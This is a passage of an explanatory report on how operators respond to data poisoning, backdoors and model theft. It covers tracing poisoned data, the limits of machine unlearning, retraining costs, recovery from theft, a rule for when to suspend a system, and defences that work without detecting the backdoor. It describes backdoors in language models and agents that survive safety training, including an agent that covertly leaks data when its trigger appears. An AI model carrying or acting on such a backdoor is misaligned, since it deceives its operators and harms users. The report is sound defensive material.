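The fingerprint check may find 200 altered pictures, but the same intruder could have uploaded others before the company made its list. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining then fails, because the new model learns the same trigger from the unidentified poison.

One way to find the remaining poison is to trace a wrong answer back to the training examples that made it possible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this once an operator has caught one successful attack. The tool groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then estimates what the model would do without a particular group. If the model would still give the wrong answer, that group is probably not responsible, so the tool sets it aside and divides up the rest.

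In tests on six kinds of poisoning, covering images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those minimum rates, it would find 968 of 1,000 poisoned images, miss 32 and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. The 32 may well be harmless, because poisoning usually needs a minimum number of examples to work. But if an attack needs 250 examples and the attacker planted 10,000, the same detection rate would leave 320, which is enough for the attack to work.

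The tool needs the complete training data, the model, and the exact input that caused the wrong answer. It only looks for the poison behind that one answer, so a second backdoor could remain. It also can't identify who supplied the poisoned pictures unless the company recorded where they came from. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that the tool performed less well on unbalanced training data. That could be a problem for the image filter if only a small share of its training pictures are banned.

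The other way is to start from examples that investigators have already confirmed. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, needed only 22 of them for a dataset of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes: two clean pictures from each class and two poisoned ones. Their program converts every picture into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to each of the 22. The score for picture i is

score = Σ gⱼ × exp(τ × sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(τ × sᵢⱼ)

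where sᵢⱼ is its similarity to confirmed picture j, and gⱼ is 1 if that picture is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much the closest matches count. The program removes any picture that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose τ is 10, and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to one confirmed poison and 0.5 to everything else. Its score is about 0.74, so the program removes it. If its similarity to that poison were 0.7 instead, its score would be about 0.30 and the program would keep it.

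The researchers first tested the program against attacks that make the model misclassify one chosen picture and need no trigger. The program found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average in every test, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It discarded only 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, though between a third and a half of the discarded pictures were clean. A rival method discarded 40% of the data to reduce one of the attacks to the same success rate.

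Backdoors were harder to remove. They worked 90% to 94% of the time before cleaning and still worked 13% to 46% of the time afterward. At 13%, an attacker who tries 20 different pictures has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, the program found only about half the poison, but that cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

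Confirming the first few poisoned pictures may be the difficult part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the correctly labelled poisoned pictures. A fingerprint check can find examples that annotators would miss, because it lists the files somebody changed. Tracing has to start instead from a wrong answer that somebody recognised as an attack, which performance monitoring is more likely to provide.

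### Repairing a poisoned model

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of particular examples from a finished model. This is called *machine unlearning*, and it was originally meant to let companies delete people's personal data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether it could also remove poison. They gave eight methods a complete list of the poisoned examples, which no operator is likely to have, and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. None of the methods removed every type of poison.

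In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.62%. Training it further on the clean pictures brought accuracy back to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for a model retrained without the poisoned pictures. But the same method typically failed against attacks on particular pictures, even when overall accuracy was good. A company that judged the repair by accuracy alone could therefore put a compromised model back into service.

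The usual test of unlearning can be misleading too. It guesses whether an example was in the training data by checking how small the model's error on it is, and by that test most of the methods seemed to work. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter one. They added faint random noise to some training pictures, kept a record of it, and later calculated for each picture

I = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖)

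ξ is the noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g is the direction in which changing the original picture increases the model's error fastest. If the noise did not influence the model, the values of I would average zero. Under this test, no method fully removed the marked pictures.

Researchers have suggested two reasons why the effects of data poisoning are hard to undo. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so reversing the change takes more computing power. They may also move the parameters in a direction that ordinary examples barely affect, so training on clean data does little to move them back. Experiments on simple linear models supported both explanations, but large networks may behave differently.

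*MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, also found that success varies considerably with the type and setting of the attack. Schoepf and Foster improved an existing method for operators who have identified only some of the poison, cutting its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning may therefore be worth trying as a stopgap, but retraining on clean data remains the benchmark.

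Further training is an equally unreliable repair for language models. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors could survive safety training, and Boisvert and colleagues later got similar results with AI agents. On τ-Bench, a backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it worked every time, even after training on a clean version of the data originally used to plant it.

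Another experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, the poisoned agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the agent never leaked data and training had nothing to correct. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and finished its task would still have earned the reward.

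### The cost of retraining a large model

A company can retrain a small image filter overnight, but a large language model may take months and, say, $50 million to retrain. Its developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training, and might hope to restart from the last one saved before the model trained on poisoned data.

If the poison came in a batch of data that the developer added 80% of the way through, restarting from there costs about $10 million. But developers usually shuffle their training data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through the run, the model reads the first of them after about

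1 / 251 ≈ 0.4%

of the run, on average. Almost every checkpoint is then suspect, and the developer has to pay for nearly the whole run again.

Unlearning with a tenth of the original computing power would cost about $5 million in this example, and Pawelczyk and colleagues consider even that much computing generous for a large model. A developer facing these costs might prefer to block the known trigger and monitor the model's outputs. That may be reasonable if investigators are confident they have found the whole attack, but the backdoor stays in the model, and anyone who obtains a copy without the block can use it.

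### Recovering from theft

Stealing a model doesn't damage the model or its data, so restoring a snapshot achieves nothing. Retraining on the same data may not help either, because many of the images the thief designed to fool the stolen copy will probably fool the new model too.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-breach Recovery* that attacks can transfer even to a model with different training data or a different design. Collecting new data may also take too long or cost too much. One collection of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions took 20 years to assemble, and an American archive of cancer data has cost $500 million.

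Neo, a system for recovering from model theft, relies on the fact that an image altered to fool one model tends to fit that model more closely than any other. It trains each new version of a model on the original data plus a different set of hidden, computer-generated data, which slightly shifts the boundaries between the model's classes. After a theft, the company replaces the stolen version with a new one but keeps the stolen version as a filter. Neo blocks any input that fits the stolen version suspiciously better than the new one.

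In tests that included face recognition and cancer classification, Neo withstood attacks after seven to ten successive thefts. Older methods, which try to build models with no shared weaknesses, couldn't reliably withstand attacks after even one. But the researchers assumed that the thief had only about 10% of the original training data, so someone who stole the whole dataset might do better. They also assumed that the company notices each theft. A company that doesn't know which version was stolen can't use that version as a filter, which is a strong practical reason to watch the access logs.

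A company without such a system can still make a stolen copy less useful. It can change the model's design as well as its data, hide the confidence scores, and limit how many pictures each new account can send. It can also have people check pictures from unfamiliar accounts, which is particularly effective because the small changes that fool a filter rarely fool a person.

### How retraining can let in new poison

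Companies also retrain models regularly to keep up with drift, and each run gives attackers another chance to poison the training data. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, describe this problem for programs that detect malware and network intrusions. Drift detectors pick out unfamiliar examples so that staff can add them to the training data. An attacker's examples are also unfamiliar, so staff may add them too.

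The researchers' detector adds random noise to each example at several strengths and records how much the model's output changes. Noise often breaks a backdoor's trigger, so they expect the output to change most for poisoned examples, less for drifted examples and least for familiar ones. Their preliminary results support this. The noise has to be strong enough to break the trigger but not so strong that it changes the output for every example.

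Requests to delete data create another risk. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who supplies training examples that have little effect together, then asks the company to delete some of them. When the company retrains without those, the remaining examples become harmful. Tests of the original model would have found nothing wrong. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that attackers can design examples that make unlearning much slower, which could occupy a company's computers when it needs them.

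A company recovering from an attack would do better to retrain on the verified snapshot first and add the newer pictures in a separate version, despite the pressure to retrain quickly and include the latest pictures. If the second version then behaves strangely, the new pictures are the most likely cause.

### When to suspend a system

Often the company has to decide whether to keep a system running before it knows whether the system is compromised. A simple rule compares the expected harm with the cost of stopping. Let p be the probability of a compromise, H the daily harm if the system is compromised and stays in use, and C the daily cost of suspending it. The company should suspend the system if

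p × H > C

With invented figures of $2 million for H and $400,000 for C, the threshold is

p = 400,000 / 2,000,000 = 20%

The probabilities from the earlier example of two monitors then lead to these decisions:

| What the company knows | Probability of compromise | Expected daily harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One performance alarm | 1.8% | $36,000 | Keep running |
| Two independent alarms | 62% | $1,240,000 | Suspend |
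| Confirmed intrusion, model not yet tested | 50% | $1,000,000 | Suspend |
| Confirmed intrusion, then a test without an alarm | 9% | $180,000 | Resume |
| Confirmed intrusion, then a test with an alarm | 99% | $1,980,000 | Stay suspended |

A confirmed intrusion can justify briefly suspending the model while staff test it, even if its answers still look normal. A single performance alarm isn't enough to justify this unless the harm is much greater or the alarm is more reliable.

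Stopping completely may not be the best option. Suppose the company can spend $100,000 a day to have people check the riskiest decisions, and this prevents 70% of the harm. These checks are worth paying for if p is above

100,000 / (0.7 × 2,000,000) ≈ 7%

Full suspension costs another $300,000 a day and prevents the remaining $600,000 of harm, so it is the better choice only when p is above 50%. Between 7% and 50%, the company should keep the system running with human checks. The 20% threshold applies only when the options are limited to running normally or stopping.

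H is the hardest figure to estimate. A backdoor with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of causing $2 billion of damage has the same expected harm as one that reliably causes $2 million a day, but the company can observe the steady losses and has to guess at the rare one. Overestimating H by a factor of ten would lower the threshold from 20% to 2%, and underestimating it by the same factor would raise the threshold above 100%, which no probability can reach.

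### Systems that can't safely stop

If stopping a system would be worse than a compromise, the threshold rises above 100%, and an operator following the rule would never suspend it. Operators can't simply switch off a system that steers a car on a motorway, adjusts a patient's ventilator or warns of incoming missiles. They have to arrange a fallback before using one. A car might slow down and pull over using simpler software that doesn't depend on the suspect model. A hospital might return to fixed alarm limits and put more nurses on the ward.

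People can take over only if there are enough of them and they still know the job. At five seconds a picture, checking all 10 million pictures the image filter handles each month would take about 87 full-time staff, and the company couldn't hire and train them in a day. Instead, it could delay pictures from new accounts, use an older filter for everyone else, and block exact copies of known banned pictures by their fingerprints. Altered copies would still get through, but some users who post banned material won't bother to alter it.

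Comiter reports that after the 2019 mosque shooting in New Zealand, Facebook's algorithms removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known copies of the video as people uploaded them. Facebook had to use other techniques to remove the remaining 300,000. The automatic system missed these copies while working as intended, and a compromised system could leave many more to remove.

Comiter argues that an attack on a content filter leaves the social network no worse off than if it had no filter. This argument makes it easier to justify keeping a suspect filter running. But a network that trusts its filter probably employs fewer reviewers and acts on fewer complaints, so when the filter fails, the network may be worse off than if it had never had one. A poisoned filter could also ban harmless pictures.

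### Protection without detection

Every response described so far requires someone to notice the compromise first. Some backdoors provably escape every practical test, so operators will probably miss some of them and also need protection that doesn't depend on detection.

One precaution is to rebuild systems on a schedule. Suppose the company reinstalls its software and retrains the filter from verified data every 30 days, even if nothing seems wrong. If an intruder secretly replaces the model file at a random moment, the next rebuild removes the replacement after 15 days on average.

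If the data was already poisoned when the company verified it, each monthly rebuild would plant the same backdoor again. If the company also adds recent pictures each time to keep up with drift, frequent rebuilding gives attackers more chances to poison the data. The precaution therefore works best against tampering with model files and software, and worst against poisoned public data.

Another precaution is to limit what the system can do. If a bank lets a model approve payments of up to $500, and no more than 1,000 a day, the bank can't lose more than $500,000 a day through those payments, even if nobody notices that the model is compromised. The limits have to be enforced by separate software that the model can't change. They also reduce H in the shutdown rule, which gives the bank more time to investigate before it has to stop the system.

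Comiter proposes deciding in advance how far to rely on AI for each task, from full autonomy to no AI. Operators should make the same decision about systems already in use and take some offline until they have fixed them. As an example of deliberate caution, Comiter cited in 2019 a US nuclear command system that still ran on 1970s technology because newer computers might introduce new weaknesses. Restricting AI also reduces its benefits. A bank that sends every payment to a person, for example, loses most of the benefit of having the model.

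*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an operator can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. Its techniques draw on *random self-reducibility*, a property that lets one work out the right answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the right answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any inputs x and r, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. A model h has learned the rule, but an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes it give a wrong answer to one particular input x. The operator never shows the model x. Instead, the operator picks r at random and calculates

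h(x + r) − h(r)

Taken separately, r and x + r are each completely random, so the trigger is no more likely to appear than any other input. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an x chosen by the attacker. If the operator repeats the calculation three times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to at most about 0.12%.

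The operator can use this method without knowing that there is a backdoor or seeing inside the model. But the method depends on a known relationship between the right answers to different inputs, and nobody knows of one for photographs. If the company added random pixels to a banned picture, it would get noise, and the filter's output for that noise would reveal nothing about the original. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that whether their defences work depends on the right answers, not on the model. For the image filter, the company would still have to rely on clean data, regular rebuilding and human checks on some of the pictures.
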